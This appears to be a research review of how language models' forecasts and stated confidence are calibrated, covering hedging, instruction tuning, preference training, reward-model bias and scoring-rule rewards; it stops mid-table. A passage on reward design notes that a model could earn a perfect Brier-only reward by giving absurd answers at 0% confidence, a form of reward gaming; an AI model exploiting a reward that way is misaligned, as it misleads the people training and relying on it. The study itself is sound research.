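The strongest evidence that models hedge too much comes from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 research each question in ten separate runs. A supervising model then looked for disagreements between the runs and searched for facts to settle them. Finally, a fixed form of Platt scaling moved every forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by √3 (about 1.73). This turns 60% into 67% and 90% into 98%.

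Several corrections were tested on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better). Averaging ten forecasts reduced the score to 0.1140, and stretching that average away from 50% reduced it to 0.1076, so stretching helped more than averaging did. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

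Alur and colleagues attribute the hedging to training on human feedback, and give two excerpts from o3's reasoning as examples. In the first, which is convincing, o3 was asked whether a swimming record that had stood for 14 years would survive another month. It calculated a chance above 99% that the record would survive any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". Some extra caution was reasonable, though, because the month included the Paris Olympics. In the second, weaker example, o3 was asked whether a corporate bond index would rise within a month. The index had risen in about 61% of past months, which o3 cited before answering 60%. The index did rise, but one outcome can't show that 60% was too low.

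Human forecasts needed a similar correction. The best-scoring multiplier was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters' median forecast. Combining forecasts can explain why the superforecasters' median was too cautious, but training on human feedback can't. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 80%. Together the clues justify 94%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 80%. Alur and colleagues took the value √3 from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work on this problem, not from a measurement of how much language models hedge. The AI system's higher multiplier may reflect some additional hedging, though both multipliers were fitted to the same few hundred questions.

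Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on the prediction market Kalshi, compares models' forecasts with market prices. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same news and prices for each event. In a sample of 100 events, most models gave lower probabilities than the market did to the propositions that turned out to be true. Llama 4 Scout was especially unlikely to give a probability near 100%, even when the market did.

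This comparison can't separate hedging from a lean towards No, because it leaves out the propositions that turned out to be false. A model that gives 0.7 where the market gives 0.8 would be hedging if it also gave 0.3 where the market gives 0.2. If it gave 0.1 there instead, its forecasts would just be lower than the market's. The market also isn't always the better guide. Across all 1,367 events, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had expected calibration errors (ECE) of 0.041 to 0.043, while the market's was 0.069. Their Brier scores were close to the market's, so any caution they showed did little to worsen their forecasts. About three-quarters of the events were in sports, where large surprises are common.

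### Certain answers and a lean towards failure

A recent test on medical trials showed quite different errors. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models for the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials had been completed rather than stopped early. The models received details such as the drugs, the sponsor and the rules for admitting patients, and answered with a whole number from 0 to 100. Of the trials, 75.4% were completed, and always forecasting that rate would have given a Brier score of 0.185.

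All four models gave completion too low a probability on average. The last column of the table shows how much each Brier score would improve if one raised every forecast by the same amount, so that the mean matched the true rate. The improvement equals the square of the gap between the mean forecast and the true rate. For Claude Opus 5.5, it is (0.754 − 0.658)², or about 0.009.

| Model | Mean forecast | Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Total gain | Gain from correcting the mean alone |
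|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.658 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.714 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.694 | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.673 | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.007 |

Claude mostly leaned too far towards predicting failure, since correcting the mean would achieve nearly all the improvement that Platt scaling did. DeepSeek leaned the same way, but its main problem was overconfidence. It answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and 22% to 26% of those answers were wrong if its other answers had an average Brier score between 0 and 0.25. Its forecasts were worse than a constant forecast of 75.4%, but they contained information, because they were clearly better than the constant after Platt scaling.

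These numbers describe how the models express confidence, but they are not a clean test of forecasting because the models may have remembered some outcomes. They could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials from the trial's design alone. The registry entry also included the number of patients enrolled, which could reveal the outcome because it is lower when a trial stops early. DeepSeek was still overconfident without the enrollment figure. Its Brier score rose to 0.258, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.162. On 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training cutoff, the models' AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.72, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 on the main set. Apparent recall of a trial can make a model more certain, and new trials remove this source of certainty, so DeepSeek might answer 0 or 100 less often on real forecasts.

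### What models predict from the question alone

Prediction markets can also be used to test models' forecasts without supplying any evidence. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, drew 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from more than 600,000 on Polymarket, covering subjects from cryptocurrency to the weather. They gave six models only the question and asked for a probability. The main results come from about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

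| Forecaster | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (not significant) |
| Base rate for every question | 0.216 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

A base-rate score of 0.216 means about 68% of the questions had the same answer. Someone who forecast this rate for every question would have scored almost as well as the larger Qwen model and better than the smaller one.

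Li and colleagues split the Brier score into reliability (calibration error), resolution (how well forecasts tell questions apart) and uncertainty. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.216, which is the uncertainty term, so the last column is resolution minus calibration error. Calibration error exceeded resolution by 0.018 for Qwen 7B, while resolution exceeded calibration error by 0.033 for Opus 4.1. This difference alone doesn't show whether a model hedges. A model that stays close to the base rate, with little resolution and little calibration error, could have the same score as one that makes more extreme forecasts and has a lot of both.

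The paper nevertheless concludes that the leading models converge on "the same hedged predictions". Its evidence is that the correlation between the models' squared errors rose from 0.42 on the older questions to 0.62 on the newer ones. This shows that the models did badly on the same questions, which would also happen if they were overconfident about the same things.

Newer versions did no better. On questions that both answered, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a significant difference, and Sonnet 4.6 was about level with Sonnet 4.5. The subject seemed to matter more than the version. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sport, though some of that gap may come from different base rates. Some groups were also very small, and the widest gap between two Claude models, 0.102 against 0.229 on geopolitics, comes from 34 questions.

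A more serious weakness is that Li and colleagues set their boundary by the earliest training cutoff among the Claude models, when they needed the latest. Sonnet 4.6 has a listed cutoff of January 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of many questions that were supposed to be new. Memory probably doesn't explain the ranking, because Opus 4.1 had the best score and its estimated cutoff of March 2025 precedes the boundary. But memory could still have made the other Claude models look more skilful than they are.

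### Does stretching still help?

If models hedge, stretching their forecasts by a fixed factor should improve them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. The multiplier was √3, the same as in the earlier work on the AIA Forecaster, which Alur had led. This time the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Nobody tested whether this small change was due to chance, but there was clearly no gain like the one for the AIA Forecaster.

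The most likely reason is that the first study stretched a combination of ten runs and the second stretched single forecasts. One line in the second paper describes the inputs as averages, but the formula and the starting score are those of single runs. Random variation makes single forecasts too extreme. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.7, but the model gives 0.5 in half of its runs and 0.9 in the other half. The forecasts of 0.9 will come true only 70% of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.25 for a single run and 0.21 for the average of many runs. Stretching the single forecasts turns 0.9 into 0.98, leaves 0.5 unchanged, and worsens the expected score to about 0.27.

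GPT-5.1's forecasts did vary a lot. Yuan and colleagues asked about each event and, separately, about its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs cut this to about 11 points and improved the Brier score to 0.1417. The paper doesn't test whether stretching those averages toward 0% or 100% would help. The result is a good reason not to stretch single forecasts from GPT-5.1, but it doesn't show that newer models have stopped hedging.

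The two studies also used different questions and weighted them differently. Yuan and colleagues gave equal weight to questions from prediction markets and questions generated from databases, whereas only 76 of the 498 questions in the earlier test came from markets. The prompt given to GPT-5.1 may also have mattered, since it included a warning that the scoring would penalize overconfidence.

### Base rates, evidence and newer models

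A fixed stretch moves forecasts away from 50%, which is the right direction only if the model's errors pull them toward 50%. In the cancer-trial test, most trials finished and the models were too pessimistic. A stretch by √3 would have lowered a forecast of 0.4 to 0.33, although the forecasts needed to rise on average. Fitted Platt scaling can correct this kind of bias because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. For rare events, a stretch can appear to correct hedging when the model is actually overestimating the probability. If a model forecasts 0.3 for events that happen 10% of the time, stretching by the same factor gives 0.19, which is better but still almost double the true rate.

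The right amount of caution also depends on the evidence a model has. Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets with and without search. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the system was badly overconfident without search. The sample is small, and the system's correction for hedging, which stretches forecasts away from 50%, may have contributed to the poor result. Nel (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, likewise found that leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than predicting the base rate. The models in Prophet Arena, which also used Kalshi, had news and prices to read, and they were well calibrated.

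A model can be slow to take evidence into account even when it has it. Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd on early dates but fell behind as events drew nearer. In Prophet Arena, several models did better than the market long before an event and worse in the last hours. A forecast that stays at 70% after decisive news looks like hedging, but the model may have missed the news or given it too little weight. Stretching such forecasts away from 50% would help only if they were already on the right side of it.

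The studies found hedging in GPT-4 in 2024 and in o3 in 2025, but they don't establish a trend away from hedging in newer models, because each study also changed the questions, the evidence and the number of runs. Current models also differ greatly from one another. On the same trials and prompts, DeepSeek's ECE was 0.219 and GPT-5.5's was 0.064. To isolate the effect of model generation, researchers would have to run old and new models on the same inputs and compare both their single forecasts and their averaged forecasts.

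### The latest ForecastBench standings

Models have improved quickly on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. The institute's later update, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by mid-2026. These included a system from Cassi AI, which ranked first, and models from xAI and Google DeepMind.

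The comparison is indirect because, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, the superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones. The benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty, which adds uncertainty. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound. One superforecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also says that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

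A system's rank on this leaderboard is also weak evidence of whether its underlying model hedges, because entrants may use search, fine-tuning and averages of several forecasts, and may already correct for hedging. The AIA Forecaster's score of 0.1076 was slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110 on the same questions, but the plain average of its ten forecasts scored 0.1140, which was slightly worse.

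## How do instruction tuning and preference training change calibration?

Released models have gone through several rounds of training, so their forecasts alone don't show which round made them too cautious or too bold. Comparing a model with its own base version helps narrow this down. On factual quizzes, base models' answer probabilities are usually close to calibrated, while those of tuned models are usually too high. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found good calibration on multiple-choice questions. Two charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023), reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

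### Why pretraining favors calibrated probabilities

Pretraining minimizes log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so a model can lower its loss by closing any systematic gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its answers on a group of yes-or-no questions but is right only 60% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.696 per question, and would fall to 0.673 if it assigned 60% instead. Long training on huge amounts of text should correct an error this simple.

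Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise for one kind of gap. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Let m be the total probability the model gives this group, and let r be the share of real text that falls in it. Now multiply the probability of every text in the group by s, and rescale everything so that the total is still 1. The loss becomes

loss(s) = constant − r ln s + ln(1 − m + s × m)

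At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of this curve is m − r, so unless m equals r, some small change in s lowers the loss. The argument holds only if the model can make this adjustment and training continues until small adjustments no longer help. It also covers only a single threshold, whereas ECE compares confidence with frequency at every level. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gave every possible text the same probability would pass this test.

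*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the idea to the meaning of an answer. It treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer and takes the share of samples with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Its main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if raising or lowering the probability of the top answer by an amount that depends only on the confidence would never reduce the model's loss.

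Applying the theorem to real models also requires assuming that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. To lower the probability of a Paris-type answer, a model has to start changing probabilities at the first token, before it has produced any of the answer. A model should therefore be calibrated when its training uses log loss, the questions resemble its training text, and it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The argument doesn't cover stated confidence.

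The paper tests this in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, with 50 samples per question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, and small ones did about as well as large ones. When models wrote out their reasoning first, they were poorly calibrated on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its final answer in advance. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the samples disagreed with it.

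### Six models with and without a chat template

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the most direct recent comparison. It tests six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in three forms: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The tuned models include everything the developer did after pretraining, so the study can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

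| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base → tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
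| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

With the plain prompt, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points on average. The chat template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Higher accuracy tends to lower ECE when a model is overconfident, so the rise in ECE probably understates the rise in confidence. The rise in ECE also varied widely between models. It was 32 points for Gemma 3 4B but only 2 for Llama 3.1 70B, and in each family it was smaller for the larger model.

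The template result is less certain. The chat prompt also uses slightly different wording for the instruction, and the test seems to have been small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracy figures are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, the size of MMLU's development set. That is enough to establish a 13-point rise but not to measure a 2.7-point rise precisely, although ECE rose with the template in all six models. A small sample also pushes up the ECE of the base models, so they may be better calibrated than the table suggests.

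The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but the numbers look more like ECE computed only on the chosen answers. A model that was certain of every answer and got 58% right would have an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.21 each over all four options, or 0.42 each over the chosen answers. The tuned Gemma 3 4B got 58% right and scored 0.42 on both. If the scores do cover only the chosen answers, the model was almost completely certain of nearly every answer.

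### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own, which they call *ownership bias*. They showed each model a question and one of the four options as the answer, placing the answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a choice among seven levels from "very low" to "very high".

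| Measure | Rise in confidence when the answer appears as the model's own | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Seven-level scale | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The size of the effect varied greatly. The stated percentage rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Similar differences appeared in school mathematics, in questions about common misconceptions, and in MMLU questions without answer options. With GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result.

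The researchers recommend putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking about confidence. This lowered ECE substantially, but mostly by making the models less confident about everything. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Confidence didn't clearly separate right options from wrong ones in either case, so the remedy is less useful for deciding which answers to check than the drop in ECE suggests.

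Ownership bias also can't explain most of the increase in calibration error from tuning. In the first experiment, ECE rose by 13 points even though the prompt had no user or assistant turns and didn't ask the model to judge an earlier answer.

### Which stage does the damage?

Instruction tuning uses the same log loss as pretraining, but preference training doesn't, so the theory of calibration suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this on three models: Mistral 7B v0.1, an instruction-tuned version of it, and that version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. The first two models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was much worse.

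A later Mistral model complicates this account. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B v0.3 on MMLU. The two had almost the same accuracy, but ECE was 0.012 for the base model and 0.223 for the tuned one. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the public description of the tuned version mentions supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback. If that description is complete, instruction tuning alone can seriously harm calibration.

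This is consistent with the theory, because log loss favors calibration only on data like the training data. A few thousand tidy example responses may differ a lot from test questions. For example, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* found that after instruction tuning on widely used languages, models became significantly more confident in languages with little training data, while their accuracy there barely improved.

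*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measures how far models' random choices are from a target distribution, not whether their answers are correct. For OLMo 2, this distance grew at every stage after pretraining. The amount of extra training does not by itself explain the increase, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trillions more tokens of ordinary pretraining, did no worse than the Qwen2.5 base model (0.168 against 0.203, where lower is better).

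### Training on facts the model already has

One explanation for why instruction tuning harms calibration is that a model that already answers a training question correctly can reduce its loss on that question only by becoming more certain. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.01. The extra certainty can then carry over to test questions the model gets wrong.

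Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* by sorting training questions by whether the model could already answer them. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on six sets of equal size, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known facts. The more known facts a set contained, the worse the calibration, both on the same quiz and on two others. Even a set with one-fifth known facts gave worse calibration than one with none.

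The training curves fit this explanation. With known facts, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together with unknown facts. By step 600, the model trained on known facts averaged over 85% confidence in both its right and its wrong answers on an unfamiliar quiz. It was also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown facts.

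This is good evidence for the effect, since the researchers varied the training data directly. But they fine-tuned models that were already instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show how much of the original damage to calibration has this cause. Removing known facts doesn't reliably fix the problem, as deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on one quiz and worsened it on another. Wang and colleagues had more success keeping the known facts and penalizing excess confidence on them, which cut Llama 3 8B's ECE by 57% on average across seven tasks. Such penalties generally lower confidence, so this result is only weak evidence about the cause.

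### Preference collapse

Suppose 70% of people prefer one response to another. A model that reflected their preferences would split the probability between the two responses 70 to 30. Preference training tends to shift nearly all the probability to the preferred response, which researchers call *preference collapse*. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose that this collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

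Their four preference-trained models had ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. The researchers chose these models partly for their poor calibration, so the numbers aren't typical of tuned models. Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in their tests, so they used a version that another developer had tuned.

The main experiments test a fix for overconfidence more than its cause. Further fine-tuning on 3,000 exam questions, with ordinary log loss on the correct letter, lowered ECE to between 0.02 and 0.07 and slightly raised accuracy. This would probably work whatever caused the overconfidence, since log loss rewards calibration on questions like those in the training set. On a separate quiz, temperature scaling did as well as this fine-tuning or better for two of the four models. Heavier fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 62% to at least 83% for three of the models, but their ECE was 0.09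 to 0.10 even with a term in the training loss meant to limit it.

Preference collapse is a plausible reason for the jump in ECE after DPO in the first Mistral lineage. It can't explain the second Mistral model's results if that model really had no preference training.

### Reward models that favor high numbers

Reward models may separately inflate the confidence that language models state. These models predict people's preferences and supply the reward during reinforcement learning. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested them on pairs of identical responses, adding a high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high confidence score, even when people had rejected the response.

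The paper reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with such a reward model worsened calibration, but its results are less clear. For Llama 3 8B, the ECE of stated confidence fell in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered six quizzes with and without written reasoning. For Mistral 7B, it rose in most comparisons, by less than 2 points each time.

The Llama result mostly reflects better accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that estimate, Llama's mean confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, but only by about 1 point on average, and accuracy usually rose by more. Mean confidence had little room to rise further because it was already between 86% and 99% before reinforcement learning.

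A variation on the experiment gives better evidence. The ordinary training prompts didn't ask for confidence, so the reward model's preference for high numbers had few chances to act. When Leng and colleagues added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, Llama's ECE was higher than after ordinary training in nine of 12 comparisons. On SciQ, a science quiz, it was 0.096 instead of 0.068, and AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so the stated numbers no longer helped to identify errors. They then repeated this training with a corrected reward model, which preferred high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. ECE on SciQ dropped to 0.027. Only the reward model differed between these last two runs, so its bias can clearly cause overconfidence in stated numbers. The experiment doesn't show that it affects answer probabilities. (Some newer methods go further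 and reward calibration against the true answer.)

### Raters who mark down hedges

The best before-and-after evidence on verbal hedging comes from an older study, *Relying on the Unreliable*. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked models exam questions with prompts that encouraged them to express doubt (hedges) or certainty (boosters), and counted both in the answers. In the GPT-3 family, hedges outnumbered boosters in the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning, but boosters outnumbered hedges after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions, though the chat version had undergone both kinds of training.

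To look for the source, they had an open reward model score short answers about capital cities written in various styles. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with boosters 0.82, and answers with hedges −1.86. In the human ratings behind this reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected responses and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seem to dislike hedges without liking boosters.

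These differences are small and don't fully explain the reversal. Raters who prefer plain statements to both hedged and boosted ones would teach a model to drop hedges, but not to add boosters. The prompts may explain part of the reversal, because they asked for an expression of certainty, and a model trained to avoid hedges might use a booster instead.

Readers treat plain statements much like confident ones. In an experiment with 25 participants, people chose to rely on an AI's answer nearly 90% of the time when it began with a phrase expressing certainty, and about as often when it had no marker of certainty or uncertainty. When the answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. A model that just stops hedging will therefore sound much more confident.

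Newer models may not follow this pattern. Developers have since changed their methods, and other kinds of training can increase hedging. In the study by Gani and colleagues, training on worked reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B's wording far more hesitant.

Standard benchmarks also discourage models from admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. They propose telling models in the prompt that a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, a right one earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

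Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense likewise blame training that aims at accuracy and doesn't measure calibration. However, right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing without rewarding high confidence in the guess. A model could answer every question, say "10% sure" where appropriate, and lose no points.

### Does asking for a number repair the damage?

If tuning makes a model's answer probabilities less well calibrated, asking the model how confident it is may help. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three question sets. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

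The 2026 results for smaller open models don't support this. Proskurina and colleagues compared three base models with their tuned versions on three quizzes. They took the model's most probable answer, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct.

| Model and quiz | ECE of answer probability, base → tuned | ECE of stated confidence, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Easy | 0.069 → 0.113 | 0.353 → 0.228 |
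| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.044 → 0.213 | 0.408 → 0.298 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.016 → 0.127 | 0.591 → 0.470 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Easy | 0.084 → 0.102 | 0.108 → 0.119 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.012 → 0.223 | 0.366 → 0.354 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.051 → 0.152 | 0.249 → 0.276 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.080 → 0.085 | 0.330 → 0.085 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.005 → 0.059 | 0.166 → 0.237 |
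| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.077 → 0.115 | 0.240 → 0.159 |

Tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities in all nine cases. It improved the calibration of stated confidence in six, but even then stated confidence was never better calibrated than the tuned model's answer probabilities. The two tied in one case, Llama on ARC-Easy.

Calibration improved partly because the base models had stated confidence far below their accuracy. On ARC-Easy, the base Llama model was right 82% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49%. The tuned version was equally accurate and stated 90%, which is much closer. Qwen's stated confidence also rose, but stayed well below its accuracy on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Easy. Tuning raised stated confidence in every case, and whether this helped depended on how the base model's stated confidence compared with its accuracy.

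Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite for stated percentages. Averaged over their six models, ECE rose from 0.39 in the base versions to 0.61 in the tuned versions with the chat template. The results probably conflict because they asked about all four options, only a quarter of which are correct, so a general rise in stated confidence looks like worse calibration. The same rise looks like an improvement when a model judges answers that are usually right. In the same test, the probability of "true" had a lower ECE than the stated percentage for all six tuned models.

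These results don't refute Tian and colleagues' 2023 finding for the models they tested, which were large commercial systems. The open models here have between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and stating a well-judged confidence number may require a more capable model. But the results do show that tuned models' stated confidence isn't always better than their answer probabilities. Anyone relying on stated confidence should check it for each model and task.

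### From quizzes to forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a known answer, and it may not carry over to forecasts, where a push towards certainty could do more harm. However, the complaints about forecasts are mostly that models are too cautious. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training made GPT-4 hedge, and Alur and colleagues blamed training on human feedback for o3's caution. Both effects could exist together, because the probability a model assigns to the text it writes is separate from the forecast that text states. Of the causes above, preference collapse concerns the probabilities of whole responses or answer letters, and the reward-model bias concerns how sure the model says it is of an answer. Neither implies that a written forecast of an event will move towards 0 or 1.

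This can be tested directly because OLMo 2 and the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 have public versions from before and after each stage of tuning. Running all of these versions on resolved forecasting questions, with the same inputs, would show whether instruction tuning or preference training makes forecasts bolder or more cautious. It would also show whether the probability a model assigns to the answer "Yes" and the probability it writes in its answer change together.

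## Can rewards based on scoring rules make a model calibrated?

When the answer to a question or the outcome of a forecast is known, researchers can reward a model for confidence that matches the facts instead of for responses that people prefer. In most experiments, this removed much of the calibration error on questions similar to those used in training, and less on other questions. In the best-documented forecasting experiment, more than half of the improvement seems to come from the model learning to shift its forecasts towards "no", which a simple correction of its outputs could also have achieved.

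### Rewarding only correct answers

The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It ignores the confidence that the model states, so the model can always claim 100% without lowering its reward. Like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticize, it also favours guessing over saying "I don't know".

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often justified. After training, the model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores by stating 100% confidence in every answer.

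This training doesn't always raise ECE, although papers often state that it worsens calibration. On HotpotQA, the untrained model already had an ECE of 0.53, because it was nearly as confident as the trained model but got only 39.7% right. On six other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3 8B on mathematics raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Yet ECE fell on all five of the paper's mathematics tests, presumably because average accuracy rose by 11 points. Discrimination worsened more clearly, with the AUROC of stated confidence falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

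The reward affects answer probabilities more directly. It increases whenever the model gives a correct answer a higher probability, so training pushes those probabilities towards certainty.

### Adding a Brier term

In Damani and colleagues' method, *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), the model states its confidence q after each answer, and the reward includes a Brier term:

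reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 2q − q², and a wrong one loses q². If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is therefore q = p. With p = 0.7, reporting 70% earns 0.49 on average, reporting 100% earns 0.40 and reporting 50% earns 0.45. A model that reports q = p earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

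The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, a model that reports its true chance p of being right earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is 0 or 1. The model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log score creates a similar problem, even with the correctness term. An honest 50% guess then earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while an absurd answer at 0% earns 0. Only answers with at least about a 65% chance of being right would earn more than an absurd one. The log score is safe for yes-or-no forecasts because the model can't choose which event to forecast.

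| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
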